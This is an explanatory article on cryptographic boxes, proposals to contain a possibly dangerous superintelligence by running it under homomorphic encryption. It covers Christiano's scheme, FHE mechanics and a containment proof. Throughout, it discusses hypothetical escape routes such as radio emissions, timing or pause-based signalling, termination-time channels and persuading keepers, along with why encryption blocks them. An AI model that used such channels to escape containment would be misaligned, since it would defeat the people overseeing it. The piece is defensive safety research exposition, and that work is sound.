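# Cryptographic boxes for running dangerous programs

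## The malign computation problem and the idea of a cryptographic box

A cryptographic box is a proposed method of running a computer program that may be dangerous. The person or organization that sets up the box, called the operator, first encrypts the program. A computer then runs the program while it stays encrypted, and the operator decrypts either nothing or only an output selected beforehand. The proposal comes from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where the program is usually a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task and whose goals might be incompatible with human survival. The same box would also hold dangerous programs that are not AIs, such as computer viruses.

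### The problem

In *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, Lysandre Terrisse (2023) used the name "malign computation problem" for what such a box should solve, which is how to run a superintelligence, or some other program capable of enormous harm, without it destroying the world. A solution only has to ensure that the world survives the run. It does not have to make the program useful. Terrisse, who described himself on his forum profile as a 19-year-old university student, published the post on 31 December 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI.

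Terrisse counts the malign computation problem among the "Hello worlds" of AI safety. A "Hello world" program only prints those two words, and is traditionally the first program a beginner writes in a new language. He groups the problem with other toy problems, such as specifying a system that would make as much diamond as it could. These problems are very easy to state, but nobody knows how to solve them. He also thinks that solving this one is necessary for solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers want. Anyone who had solved alignment would know how to create a superintelligence that does not destroy the world.

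The argument seems right about the problem, but it does not apply to the box. Someone who knew how to build a superintelligence with harmless goals could run it without encryption, and would have solved the malign computation problem, at least for that program. Terrisse writes that, in the best case, researchers would change the system's objectives, but he concedes that work on boxes gives no insight into how to do so. A perfect box would hold a program with any goals, so its builder need not learn anything about goals.

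Terrisse works on boxes anyway because, as he argued in reply to a reader, an unconditional proof of safety seems possible only for control (preventing a superintelligence from achieving bad objectives) and nearly impossible for alignment. He added that alignment is still the more promising line of work if the first superintelligence is a long way off, which implies that the case for boxes is strongest if it will arrive soon.

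### Why an ordinary sandbox seemed too weak

Programmers run untrusted code every day, usually in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, devices and network connections the code can reach. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) surveyed these tools as ways to contain an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, and concluded that no existing tool is adequate alone. Security researchers were still finding holes in operating-system sandboxes and in virtual machines, which simulate a whole computer inside another one. Even flawless software would not be enough, because certain patterns of memory access can corrupt neighbouring memory in the hardware itself, and attackers had already done this with a script running in a web browser.

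Disconnecting the machine from every network (an air gap) removes the most obvious route out, but Babcock and colleagues did not think it sufficient either. Developers tend to create unplanned connections to get around technical problems, and a program can in principle transmit by radio without any radio equipment, by adjusting its computation so that the circuits emit a signal.

Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) started from this last difficulty. A program with no network connection and no screen, whose output no human ever reads, still runs on a computer that gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation. Christiano wrote that it is "honestly hard to say what a superintelligence could do with such a channel", but he did not describe an attack that uses one. This is openly an argument from ignorance. Radio leaks from computers are well documented, whereas serious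 harm done through waste heat is speculation. The argument still raises a real difficulty for sandboxing, because the designer has to list the routes out and close each one, and a superintelligence may well find routes that the designer missed.

Encryption offers a different approach. The machine still emits heat and radiation, but the data it handles look like noise to anyone without the key. If the emissions carry no trace of what the program is doing, the program cannot use them to produce any particular effect, even if the designer did not anticipate that route.

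### Keys, ciphertexts and interpreters

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into unreadable data, the ciphertext, by means of a key. The simplest scheme is the one-time pad, which Terrisse (2026), in *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI*, explains with a single bit. Let the plaintext be a bit *m*, and let the key *k* be the result of a fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1. The ciphertext is

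*c* = *m* ⊕ *k*,

where ⊕ ("exclusive or", or XOR) gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Whether *m* is 0 or 1, the ciphertext comes out as 0 half the time and as 1 half the time. Someone who sees *c* without *k* therefore has the same beliefs about *m* as before, or in symbols P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*). The holder of the key recovers the plaintext by computing *c* ⊕ *k*.

The ciphertext alone contains no information about the secret, so even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power cannot learn anything about it. This property is called information-theoretic security.

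Most encryption in use gives a weaker guarantee, called computational security. Christiano's box uses one such kind, public-key encryption, which has a pair of keys. The operator publishes the public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and keeps the secret key, without which decryption is impracticable. The scheme counts as secure if nobody without the secret key can efficiently tell the encryptions of two different messages apart. An observer with unlimited computing power could still recover the plaintext, so security depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard for any feasible computer. Nobody has proved an assumption of this kind because, as Terrisse notes, a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science.

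The one-time pad hides a stored message but offers no general way to compute with it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer that holds only ciphertexts and the public key carry out any computation on the hidden data and obtain the encrypted result. This computer is called the evaluator.

One reader of Christiano's post objected that homomorphic encryption protects a program's inputs but not the program itself, which is what a box must hide. Christiano replied that the two are equivalent. An interpreter is a fixed, public program that takes another program as its input and executes it, so the second program is data to the interpreter. The operator encrypts the boxed program, and the evaluator runs the interpreter on the ciphertext.

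The reader had in mind an impossibility theorem about obfuscation. Obfuscating a program means hiding how it works while still letting anyone run it and read its outputs. The theorem does not apply to a homomorphically encrypted program, because such a program produces only encrypted outputs.

Terrisse's example of an interpreter is Conway's Game of Life, in which a grid of cells evolves step by step under a few simple rules. A suitable starting grid can carry out any computation that a computer can. The rules are the interpreter, and the starting grid is the boxed program. The evaluator applies the same well-known rules at every step to a grid it cannot read. It learns only the size of the grid and the number of steps, and the operator can hide the true values of both by padding the grid with extra cells and asking for more steps than the program needs.

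### Christiano's scheme

Christiano's own example is Hal, an AI that can improve itself. Nobody has shown that Hal is "friendly", the usual word in 2010 for an AI whose goals are good for humanity, and it would probably do terrible damage if someone simply switched it on. But Hal may be clever enough to design a friendly successor. Christiano supposes that researchers have an automatic test that recognises some class of friendly systems with certainty.

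1. The operator encrypts Hal, along with whatever information about the world Hal needs, and keeps the secret key well away from the evaluator.
2. The evaluator runs the encrypted Hal for a couple of hours. Anything that Hal outputs is encrypted as well.
3. The operator destroys Hal and has the friendliness test run on the encrypted output. The test yields one encrypted bit, pass or fail, and the operator decrypts that bit alone.
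4. After a fail, the operator does nothing more. After a pass, the evaluator runs the successor, still in encrypted form, and the operator decrypts the successor's output.

The argument for safety is that if running the encrypted Hal affected the outside world in a way that a feasible computation could detect, an observer could use that effect to tell Hal from a harmless program under the same encryption, which a secure scheme rules out. Christiano concluded that the operator could run the program "in perfect safety". His main caveat was that the automatic check, which he called the arbiter, must not leave the program enough room to do harm through the output it approves.

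The friendliness test is the least plausible part of the story. After readers said so, he added a note agreeing that such a test is probably incredibly hard to devise, but he did not regard it as the core of the proposal. The same box could instead use a simpler check for a problem with one correct and verifiable answer, so that the operator sees the answer only if it is right.

### The suspect changes places

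Cryptographers developed homomorphic encryption to let people use computers they do not trust, not to confine anything. For example, a hospital might want a company's servers to analyse its patients' records without the company reading them. In *Private AI*, a set of slides on the technique, Lauter (2017) compares this to handing gold to a jeweller. The owner locks the gold in a box, keeps the key, lets the jeweller work on it through built-in gloves, and unlocks the box afterwards. The box protects the gold, which is valuable and harmless, from a jeweller the owner does not trust.

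A cryptographic box for a dangerous program uses the same technique, but here the threat is the encrypted program rather than the evaluator. The evaluator is an honest machine that the operator may well own, and it still learns nothing about what is in the box. Christiano's contribution was to treat this secrecy as containment, on the reasoning that a program cannot affect an evaluator that learns nothing about it. Ordinary users of the technique never had to ask whether secrecy really does amount to containment, because the data they encrypt, such as patients' records, poses no threat to the evaluator.

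The last step is also different. Lauter's owner unlocks the box without hesitation to get the finished jewellery, but when the operator of a cryptographic box decrypts the output, something dangerous could come out.

### Running a program and getting something out of it

The term "cryptographic box" covers two aims with different requirements. The modest aim is to run a program without ever decrypting anything. This answers the malign computation problem as Terrisse posed it, and requires only that the encryption hold and that no physical leak bypass it. Christiano's more ambitious aim is to extract a chosen output, which also requires a trustworthy check on the output and a secret key that exists somewhere while a potential superintelligence is running.

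When a reader asked why anyone would run a system whose results nobody may see, Terrisse answered that he does not think running a superintelligence is ever useful, and that he would not approve of a team that tried to build one, even if it had no plan to decrypt anything. His aim is more modest: to have a box available in case somebody runs one anyway. This position is consistent, but people who build a superintelligence presumably want something from it, and a box that returns nothing gives them little reason to use it.

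### From 2010 to 2026

Christiano, who described himself as a cryptographer and not an AI researcher, proposed the idea in a December 2010 post. Craig Gentry had shown only the year before that fully homomorphic encryption was possible. Alignment research agendas were still linking to the post in 2018 and 2023. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues classed the approach as "heavy" containment, which would severely hamper the performance or usefulness of the system inside, but they allowed that such methods might one day provide a gold standard.

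Terrisse came to the idea through a different source, Andrew Trask's 2017 tutorial *Building Safe A.I.* The tutorial showed how to train a neural network in homomorphically encrypted form, so that a human with the key would control what happened to its intelligence. A commenter on the tutorial's LessWrong page objected that a superintelligence could probably still talk its keeper into releasing it. This objection applies only if someone decrypts the outputs and reads them.

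The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) then covered Trask's method in a few sentences under "Other", noting that a human operator who holds the secret key can choose when to decrypt. It left out Christiano's automatic check, which was the part that answered the worry about persuasion.

Terrisse read those sentences in August 2022 and, by his own account, forgot them. He remembered them in April 2023 during a lesson on web programming, when he noticed that handling a request from a malicious user resembles boxing a superintelligence. Trask's code impressed him, but he saw its reliance on unproven assumptions as a weakness, and in the December 2023 post he planned a box for quantum computers that would not need them. He later found that the quantum protocol he had chosen leaks information about the program.

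*FHE can't save us* (2024) judged encrypted execution infeasible for the foreseeable future because it makes programs run between a thousand and a million times slower. In July 2026 Terrisse replaced homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s in which several computers work on data split among them without any of them learning the data. His version divides the program among three computers and doesn't rely on unproven assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard.

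## How a program can run while it stays encrypted

Christiano's box depends on fully homomorphic encryption. The simplest such scheme uses only whole-number arithmetic. Van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan devised it as a simpler variant of Craig Gentry's original construction, and Gentry (2010) used it in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* to explain the subject to a general computer science audience.

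### Hiding a bit in a whole number

The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, the operator picks two random whole numbers, a large one *q* and a small one *r* (which may be negative), and computes

*c* = *pq* + 2*r* + *m*.

To decrypt, the operator computes

*m* = (*c* mod *p*) mod 2,

which means dividing *c* by *p* and checking whether the remainder is odd or even. The remainder here is the one nearest zero, so it lies between −*p*/2 and *p*/2. The division removes *pq* and leaves 2*r* + *m*. Since 2*r* is always even, an odd remainder means that the bit was 1, and an even remainder means that it was 0. Cryptographers call this remainder the noise of the ciphertext.

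Suppose *p* = 1001. With *q* = 5 and *r* = 3, the bit 1 becomes 5005 + 6 + 1 = 5012. With *q* = 8 and *r* = −2, the same bit becomes 8008 − 4 + 1 = 8005. The evaluator doesn't have the key, but it can add and multiply these two ciphertexts like any other numbers.

| Ciphertext | Noise | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5012 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8005 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5012 + 8005 = 13,017 | 4 | 0 | 1 XOR 1 = 0 |
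| 5012 × 8005 = 40,121,060 | −21 | 1 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| 40,121,060 squared | 441 | 1 | 1 |
| that square × 5012 | 3087, which leaves remainder 84 | 0 | 1 |

Adding two ciphertexts adds their noise. A sum is odd only if exactly one of its terms is odd, so addition performs XOR on the hidden bits. Multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies their noise and adds some multiple of 1001, which the division removes. A product is odd only if both factors are odd, so multiplication performs AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1.

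Together, the sum and the product give the encrypted result of 1 + 1. In binary, that result is 10. XOR gives the last digit and AND gives the carry, so 13,017 hides the 0 and 40,121,060 hides the 1. The evaluator has done this addition without access to either number or to the total. Longer calculations work the same way, because XOR, AND and the constant 1 are enough to build every other logical operation. Gentry notes that a computation corresponds to a circuit, a fixed network of such operations (gates), with roughly as many gates as the computation has steps.

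The scheme needs the noise for secrecy. Without it, the two ciphertexts would be 5005 and 8008, exact multiples of the key, and an attacker could find their greatest common divisor, 1001, in a few subtractions using Euclid's method. Applied to 5012 and 8005, the same method gives 1, which is useless to the attacker. An attacker could still find a key as small as 1001 by trial and error, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover a very large key from noisy multiples of it, and the scheme is secure only if there isn't one. At the usual security level of 128 bits, Gentry's example formulas give a key of about 16,000 bits and a ciphertext of about four gigabytes for each encrypted bit.

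To turn this into public-key encryption, the operator publishes a list of encryptions of 0. Anyone can then encrypt a bit by adding it to the sum of a random selection from the list. With the key 1001, for instance, 2004 and 3007 both encrypt 0. Adding the bit 1 to their sum gives 5012, the first ciphertext in the table.

### From noise to bootstrapping

The last row of the table shows the scheme failing. Decryption is reliable only while the noise is below *p*/2, which is 500.5 here, and a noise of 441 is just inside that limit. Multiplying once more by 5012, whose noise is 7, raises the noise to 3087. Dividing that by 1001 leaves a remainder of 84, which is even, so the operator reads 0 when the correct answer is 1. The error is not visible in the ciphertext, and the evaluator could not check for it without the key.

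A larger key only postpones the failure. Multiplying two encrypted values produces noise with about as many digits as their two noises combined, so any key allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. A program that runs for hours would exceed the limit of any practical key.

If the operator decrypted the data from time to time and encrypted them afresh, the noise would return to its starting level. But then the boxed program's state would repeatedly appear in plaintext on some machine, which is what the box exists to prevent. Gentry's main idea in 2009 was that the evaluator can do this refreshing itself, without seeing the plaintext. Decryption is a computation like any other, with the bits of the ciphertext and the bits of the key as inputs, so the evaluator can carry it out under encryption:

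1. The operator encrypts the bits of the secret key under a second public key and gives the result to the evaluator.
2. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the evaluator runs the decryption procedure on it as a circuit, using the encrypted key bits in place of the real ones.
3. Decryption yields the hidden bit *m*, as it always does. Because the key bits were encrypted, *m* comes out encrypted as well, under the second key.

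Decryption discards the old noise, and the new ciphertext carries only the noise added by the decryption circuit. Cryptographers call this bootstrapping. It works only if the decryption circuit is short enough that the new ciphertext can go through at least one more gate. If it is, the evaluator can alternate between computing and refreshing the ciphertext indefinitely.

The whole-number scheme does not quite meet this condition, because dividing one very long number by another takes too many multiplications in sequence. Gentry solves this by publishing a hint about the key. The hint is a long list of numbers, and a small, secret selection of them adds up to 1/*p*. The evaluator multiplies the ciphertext by every number on the list in advance, so decryption only has to add up the few products that belong to the selection. This requires the further assumption that nobody can efficiently find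 the selection.

The operator can prepare a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but the length of the chain limits how long the computation can be. Encrypting a single key under itself removes the limit. This requires assuming that such an encryption is safe to publish, which cryptographers call circular security. Gentry knew of no attack on his scheme that exploits the self-encryption, but wrote that circular security is typically hard to prove. With either method, the evaluator keeps an encrypted copy of the secret key throughout the run.

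### The schemes in use

Software in 2025 and 2026 uses schemes built on a related problem, learning with errors. In the form that Ajorian and Biçer (2026), in *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping*, describe, the secret key is a list of numbers **s**. A ciphertext consists of a random list **a** and the single number

*b* = ⟨**a**, **s**⟩ + Δ*m* + *e*,

where ⟨**a**, **s**⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, Δ is a fixed spacing, *e* is a small random error, and all the arithmetic wraps around at some fixed number. The holder of the key subtracts ⟨**a**, **s**⟩ and rounds what remains to the nearest multiple of Δ. This fails if the error reaches Δ/2, just as the whole-number scheme fails at *p*/2.

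Since the error follows a bell curve, there is always some chance of failure. If Δ/2 lies six standard deviations out, about two ciphertexts in a billion decrypt wrongly. That may be acceptable for a short calculation, but a run of a trillion gates would produce about two thousand wrong bits. A longer run therefore needs a wider margin. At ten standard deviations, the chance is around one in 10²³. A wrong bit would spoil the boxed program's calculation but would not reveal anything to the evaluator.

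The best-known schemes differ in what they encrypt and how they manage noise. TFHE ("fast fully homomorphic encryption over the torus") usually encrypts each bit separately and bootstraps at nearly every gate. Its bootstrapping also applies a lookup table to the encrypted value, so one operation both computes the gate and resets the noise. BGV and BFV, which are closely related, do exact arithmetic on integers. They pack many integers into one ciphertext, so a single multiplication acts on all of them at once. The drawback is that combining numbers in different positions requires computationally intensive rotations, as *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) explains for BFV. CKKS packs data in the same way but works with approximate real numbers, so its decrypted results are slightly off even when the computation runs correctly.

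BFV and CKKS often run without bootstrapping. In this approach, called levelled encryption, the user chooses parameters large enough for the noise of the entire calculation. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026) found that levelled encryption is usually faster for simple linear calculations but hard to fit to larger models, and used TFHE for its tests. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) recommends TFHE for long sequences of multiplications because it bootstraps quickly.

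Speed separates the schemes less clearly than it did in 2020, when bootstrapping took on the order of ten milliseconds in TFHE and minutes in BGV. In *TUTTI*, Köstler and Guimarães (2026) refreshed a single CKKS value in 4.6 milliseconds on 32 processor threads, compared with 7.3 milliseconds for a leading TFHE library on the same machine. They caution that the two operations are not equivalent, because TFHE applies a lookup table to an exact value, while their method refreshes an approximate one, here to about 6.5 bits of precision. They also report that the fastest way to bootstrap BFV ciphertexts is now through CKKS.

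For a box, exactness probably matters more than saving a few milliseconds. A single wrong bit can turn one instruction into another, so an interpreter for arbitrary code needs an exact scheme, and TFHE is the natural choice. CKKS might be better if the boxed program were a neural network, which mostly does arithmetic that tolerates rounding.

### From encrypted bits to an encrypted program

All of these schemes encrypt data, and the boxed program can be treated as data if a public interpreter runs it. If the interpreter is the Game of Life, the evaluator only has to apply three rules at each step. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

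Let *x* be the encrypted state of a cell, 1 for alive and 0 for dead. The evaluator adds up the encrypted states of the eight neighbours, using the same binary addition as in the example of one plus one. The count comes out as encrypted binary digits. Call the ones digit *n*₀, the twos digit *n*₁ and the fours digit *n*₂. The cell's next state is then

*n*₁ · (1 − *n*₂) · (*n*₀ OR *x*).

The first two factors are both 1 only if the count is two or three. If it is three, *n*₀ is 1 and the cell will be alive whatever it was before. If it is two, the cell keeps its present state. The evaluator applies this formula to every cell on the grid at each step.

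Suppose the hidden grid contains only a row of three live cells. At the next step, the middle cell survives, the two end cells die, and the cells directly above and below the middle come alive, so the row becomes a column. The evaluator runs the same gates for these five cells as for every other cell. An ordinary simulation would skip the empty regions to save time, but, as a reader of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* pointed out, the evaluator cannot tell which regions are empty.

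Because the rules are fixed, the evaluator performs a published list of additions and multiplications in a published order, while the boxed program's instruction that they carry out stays hidden. This also addresses a sharper version of the objection that homomorphic encryption hides data but not code. One commenter argued that manipulating hidden data does not let a machine "perform operations without knowing what operations they are". That is true, but the evaluator does not need to do this because the operations it performs are public.

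In a language with only two instructions, an encrypted bit *b* can encode which one to run, where 1 means "XOR the two inputs" and 0 means "AND them". The evaluator computes both the XOR and the AND, then uses *b*, still encrypted, to keep one result and cancel the other. It performs the same known operations whichever instruction *b* encodes, so the instruction is just one more unknown input. A language with a hundred instructions works the same way but takes more computation.

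The boxed program never issues an instruction to the physical processor, because only the interpreter runs unencrypted. Christiano made this point in reply to another reader, who imagined the boxed AI examining the processor's instructions until it found one whose radiation could interfere with a wireless network. The boxed program can determine which of its own instructions comes next, but the processor executes the interpreter's gates in the same order regardless.

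Matsuoka, Banno and colleagues built an interpreter of this kind that runs ordinary software, described in *Virtual Secure Platform* (2020). They wrote out the circuit of a small processor and replaced each logic gate with its TFHE counterpart. The user compiles a C program, encrypts both its instructions and its data, and sends them to a server, which runs the processor circuit repeatedly, at somewhat under a second per clock cycle. An earlier encrypted processor supported only one instruction and had no compiler. Matsuoka and colleagues designed their system to protect customers from a prying cloud company, but technically it is what Christiano asked for, a public machine that executes a program without being able to decrypt it.

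### Branches, memory and loops

An ordinary computer avoids most unnecessary work by reading its data. It follows one branch of a program and ignores the other, fetches only the memory cell it needs, and stops when it has finished. The evaluator can't do any of these things because the data it works on is encrypted.

Take a branch first. The program is to continue with the value *x* if a condition *b* is 1, and with the value *y* if *b* is 0. Since *b* is encrypted, the evaluator prepares both values and computes

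*b* · *x* + (1 − *b*) · *y*,

which equals *x* or *y* as required. Rearranged as *y* + *b* · (*x* − *y*), this takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition.

With the toy key, let *x* be 5012, which hides a 1, and let *y* be 2004, which hides a 0, so that *x* − *y* is 3008. If the condition is 8005 (a hidden 1), the evaluator obtains 2004 + 8005 × 3008 = 24,081,044. The noise is −13, so the result decrypts to 1, the value of *x*. If the condition is 3007 (a hidden 0), the evaluator obtains 2004 + 3007 × 3008 = 9,047,060. The noise is 22, so the result decrypts to 0, the value of *y*. The evaluator performs the same three steps in both cases and, without the key, cannot tell from either result which value the formula selected.

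Ten branches in a row allow 1,024 paths, so an evaluator that had to follow whole sections of code on both sides of every branch would quickly have too many paths to compute. An interpreter avoids this by keeping the position of the next instruction in an encrypted counter. A branch then only selects a new value for the counter, either the position to jump to or the next position. Because the evaluator cannot read the counter, it has to fetch each instruction without knowing its position.

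To read from a hidden address, the evaluator has to touch every cell of the memory. With four cells, the address consists of two encrypted bits. The evaluator uses one bit to select between the first and second cells and between the third and fourth, then uses the other bit to select between the two results. This takes three selections, and in general a memory of *n* cells takes *n* − 1 selections per read. To write, the evaluator recomputes every cell, giving the target cell its new value and every other cell the value it already had.

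Gentry explained that the evaluator must process every ciphertext, because skipping half of them would reveal that the hidden data in that half did not affect the result. Searching a sorted list of a million names normally takes about twenty look-ups, but on encrypted data it takes a million. In *FHE for RAM computation from RingLWE*, Lin, Mook and Wichs give the example of a private web search, where Google would have to read the entire internet to answer each encrypted query. A reader of Christiano's post estimated that a boxed program with 500 megabytes of memory would run at least 500 million times slower. Christiano agreed that such a program would be very slow, but expected a much smaller slowdown for programs in languages like Lisp, which suit the conversion better.

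Lin, Mook and Wichs (2022) showed an exception to this rule in *Doubly Efficient Private Information Retrieval and Fully Homomorphic RAM Computation*. If the server first reorganises a database into a special form, it can answer private queries by reading only a small part of it. The places it reads depend only on the encrypted query, so they do not reveal which entry the user wanted. The result weakens Gentry's argument, because touching every cell is not logically necessary once the data have been prepared. However, Okada, Player and colleagues described the proposal as purely theoretical, and a box built with present software would still have to touch every cell.

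Loops are difficult because a program may repeat one until some condition holds, and the evaluator cannot see whether it holds yet. No general method can work out in advance how long an arbitrary program will take, since that would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. Matsuoka and colleagues gave this as their reason for using a scheme with bootstrapping, as levelled encryption requires a known length. The operator of a box sets a number of steps before the run begins. If the program finishes early, it sets an encrypted "finished" bit, and from then on each step selects the old state over the new one. The evaluator still computes every remaining step, but the program's state no longer changes. If the program has not finished when the steps run out, it stops where it is.

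### Why the boxed program cannot pause

Years after Christiano's post, a commenter argued that encryption might not be enough to contain the program. He pointed out that real cryptographic systems often leak secrets through timing, even when the mathematics is sound. He suggested that a superintelligence might pause its computation, or imitate a pause with a tight loop, and send Morse code by alternating long and short stretches of work. He admitted that this method was probably naive, but thought a superintelligence would probably find something like it.

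Christiano answered that an encrypted computation cannot pause. On an ordinary computer, a program pauses by asking the operating system to stop running it, and the operating system can read the request. In the box, a "wait" instruction is just a few more encrypted bits. The evaluator still runs the full circuit for that step, which leaves the hidden state unchanged. A tight loop fails for the same reason, as does spelling out a message in the pattern of branches, which a reader had suggested in 2010. The evaluator runs the same gates in the same order at every step, whether the boxed program "just gave up and is sitting there", as Christiano put it in an earlier reply, or is designing a weapon.

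The commenter was right, however, that timing attacks have broken systems with sound mathematics. These attacks work by observing a computer that handles secrets in readable form, such as a secret key, but the evaluator holds no such secrets. Christiano accepted that the danger remains for the machine that encrypts the program.

His answer also assumes that nobody takes shortcuts, which are tempting because running a box takes so much computation. An operator might reasonably want to switch the machine off as soon as the program has finished, and might arrange to decrypt the "finished" bit after every step. The program could then send a message through its choice of when to stop. With a million steps to choose from, the message could carry about 20 bits, far more than the single bit that Christiano's scheme lets out. Any design that decrypts a condition to avoid computing both branches would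 open the same kind of channel, and a program with many branches could use it many times. Containment therefore depends on keeping to the fixed schedule, including the computation it wastes.

### What the evaluator still learns

The evaluator knows the padded size of the program, the number of steps, and which interpreter it is running. It also knows the length of the output, because a circuit has a fixed number of output wires. In Gentry's example, a user who asks for files matching an encrypted query has to say beforehand how much data to send back. The server then cuts the answer off at that length or pads it with zeros.

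A simple way to pad these figures is to round each one up to the next power of two. An observer then learns only which of 44 possible sizes a program of up to a terabyte falls under, which is less than six bits of information. Rounding up at most doubles both the memory and the number of steps, but since each step has to touch the whole memory, the total work could rise fourfold. An operator who wanted to reveal even less could run every program in a box of one standard size, but every run would then take as much work as the largest program. Conversely, Gentry observes that a user willing to reveal that the relevant files lie in a certain 1% of the data can reduce the work a hundredfold.

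Containment depends more on who sets the figures than on how precise they are. The operator fixes the memory, the number of steps and the output length before the run starts, and nothing the program does can alter them. But in Christiano's scheme, Hal writes a second program, its successor, which the evaluator runs next. If the evaluator gave the successor only as much memory as it needed, Hal could send a message through the successor's length, which can be read without decrypting its code. The operator therefore has to reserve a space of fixed size for the successor before Hal starts, and run whatever is in it for a fixed number of steps.

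## Why secrecy should mean containment, and what that assumes

Once the operator fixes the memory, the number of steps and the output length, two encrypted runs of the same size differ only in their ciphertexts. The argument for containment is that nothing outside the box can respond to that difference. Christiano makes this argument in two sentences of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, as a proof by contradiction.

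### The proof

Let *P* be the boxed program and *P*₀ a harmless program padded to the same size, such as one that only counts upwards. An observer *D* is any procedure that watches an encrypted run and then accepts or rejects. *D* might accept if a radio in the next building picks up a message, or if the city loses power the following day. The box contains *P* if, for every feasible *D*,

|Pr[*D* accepts a run of Enc(*P*)] − Pr[*D* accepts a run of Enc(*P*₀)]| is negligible.

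Here Enc(*P*) is the encryption of *P*, and the probabilities are over the random numbers used to generate the keys and ciphertexts. "Negligible" means too small to detect in any practical number of trials.

Suppose the condition fails, and running the encrypted *P* blacks out the city half the time, while running the encrypted *P*₀ does so once in a thousand runs. Someone who had one of the two ciphertexts, picked by a coin toss, but not the secret key could run it, wait a day, and guess *P* if the lights went out and *P*₀ if they stayed on. They would be right about three times in four. Under a secure scheme, nobody without the key can do noticeably better than one in two. So if the scheme is secure, running the encrypted *P* can't cause blackouts noticeably more often than running the encrypted *P*₀.

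If a scheme encrypts bit by bit, its basic guarantee covers a single bit. To extend it to a whole program, we can turn Enc(*P*) into Enc(*P*₀) by replacing one hidden bit at a time. If no replacement changes *D*'s probability of accepting by more than ε, replacing all *n* bits changes it by at most *n*ε. A one-terabyte program has about 2⁴³ bits, so with ε at 2⁻¹²⁸, *D*'s probabilities of accepting Enc(*P*) and Enc(*P*₀) differ by at most 2⁻⁸⁵, or about one part in 4 × 10²⁵.

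### Heat, radiation and timing

Secure encryption is defined against an observer who has the public key and the ciphertexts, not one who can also measure a chip's temperature. But the evaluator works only with the public key, the ciphertexts and the encrypted copy of the secret key that bootstrapping requires, so its heat, radiation and timing depend on these data and on how the machine is built. Anyone with the same data and a description of the machine could calculate the emissions, or build a second machine and measure them. An observer who could tell *P* from *P*₀ by the emissions could therefore do so from the ciphertexts alone, which would break the encryption.

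For the same reason, the evaluator can have flaws that would ruin an ordinary cryptographic system. The commenter who suggested that the program might pause also mentioned Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that let programs read data they should not be able to access, and asked how anyone could know that the box had no such flaw. Christiano replied that cryptographers already assume that the computer running the encrypted computation is hostile, "so it can be as imperfect as you want". An evaluator with both flaws would leak ciphertexts, which reveal nothing if the scheme is secure.

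Another reader suggested that a program with a copy of the public key could send a signal by encrypting random messages until it found one whose ciphertext looked meaningful from outside. This works with the simplest form of RSA, an older public-key scheme in which each message has exactly one ciphertext. But Christiano pointed out that homomorphic encryption has to be randomised. In the toy scheme with the key 1001, the bit 1 became 5012 one time and 8005 another. The boxed program can choose its hidden bits, but it cannot predict their ciphertexts because it does not know the operator's random numbers.

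### What the argument takes for granted

The condition covers only observers without the secret key, so Christiano required the encrypted AI to be "sufficiently isolated from the private key". If a machine in the same room held the key, the two runs might affect that machine differently, and the proof would not rule that out. Isolating the key, and preventing it from leaking while the operator uses it, is a separate engineering problem.

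The step from emissions to ciphertexts also assumes that a feasible computer could simulate the physics around the evaluator. Ordinary computers seem unable to simulate every quantum system efficiently, so the observers in the condition must include quantum computers, and the scheme must be secure against them. Christiano accepted that the laws of physics might differ from what physicists expect, and might even include a law that happens to break his scheme.

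By a rough count, fully simulating a room would also take more computation than breaking the scheme at the usual security level of 128 bits. A room of 40 cubic metres holds about 10²⁷ molecules of air, and tracking each of them for two hours, in steps of 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, takes nearly 10⁴⁶ updates. An attacker needs only about 3 × 10³⁸ operations to break the scheme. A difference that showed up only in such a simulation would therefore not contradict the scheme's security. It is hard to believe that air molecules would break a cipher by accident, but an operator who wants the proof to cover them needs a higher security level, such as 256 bits, at which an attack takes about 10⁷⁷ operations.

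The harmless program *P*₀ must actually be harmless, because the proof shows only that running *P* is as safe as running *P*₀. This is easy to arrange, since the operator can choose any program of the right size. But the comparison leaves out how people might act on what they know, and the operator knows which program is in the box even though the ciphertexts do not reveal it. One reader thought a boxed AI might put moral pressure on its keepers merely through what they believed was happening inside. Christiano replied that an AI able to do this without communicating would be dangerous even before anyone boxed it.

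The software must also do what the mathematics describes, and readers objected that cryptographic software often has bugs. Christiano conceded in 2010 that proving an implementation correct was well beyond the verification tools of the time. He still expected existing methods to give reasonable confidence, because most failures occur in the system around the encryption, and here that system is very simple. One critic preferred a plain sandbox that denies access by checking a single bit, arguing that anyone who could not get that right should not be trusted with cryptography. That check is easier to inspect, but a program in a sandbox can probe for a bug and see what happens. A program in the box gets no feedback from the evaluator, so it would have to exploit a bug blindly.

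Finally, the condition holds only until the operator decrypts something. If *P* passes a test that *P*₀ fails, the decrypted result distinguishes them. The encryption may still be secure, but from then on safety also depends on what the operator chose to decrypt.

### The unproven hardness assumption

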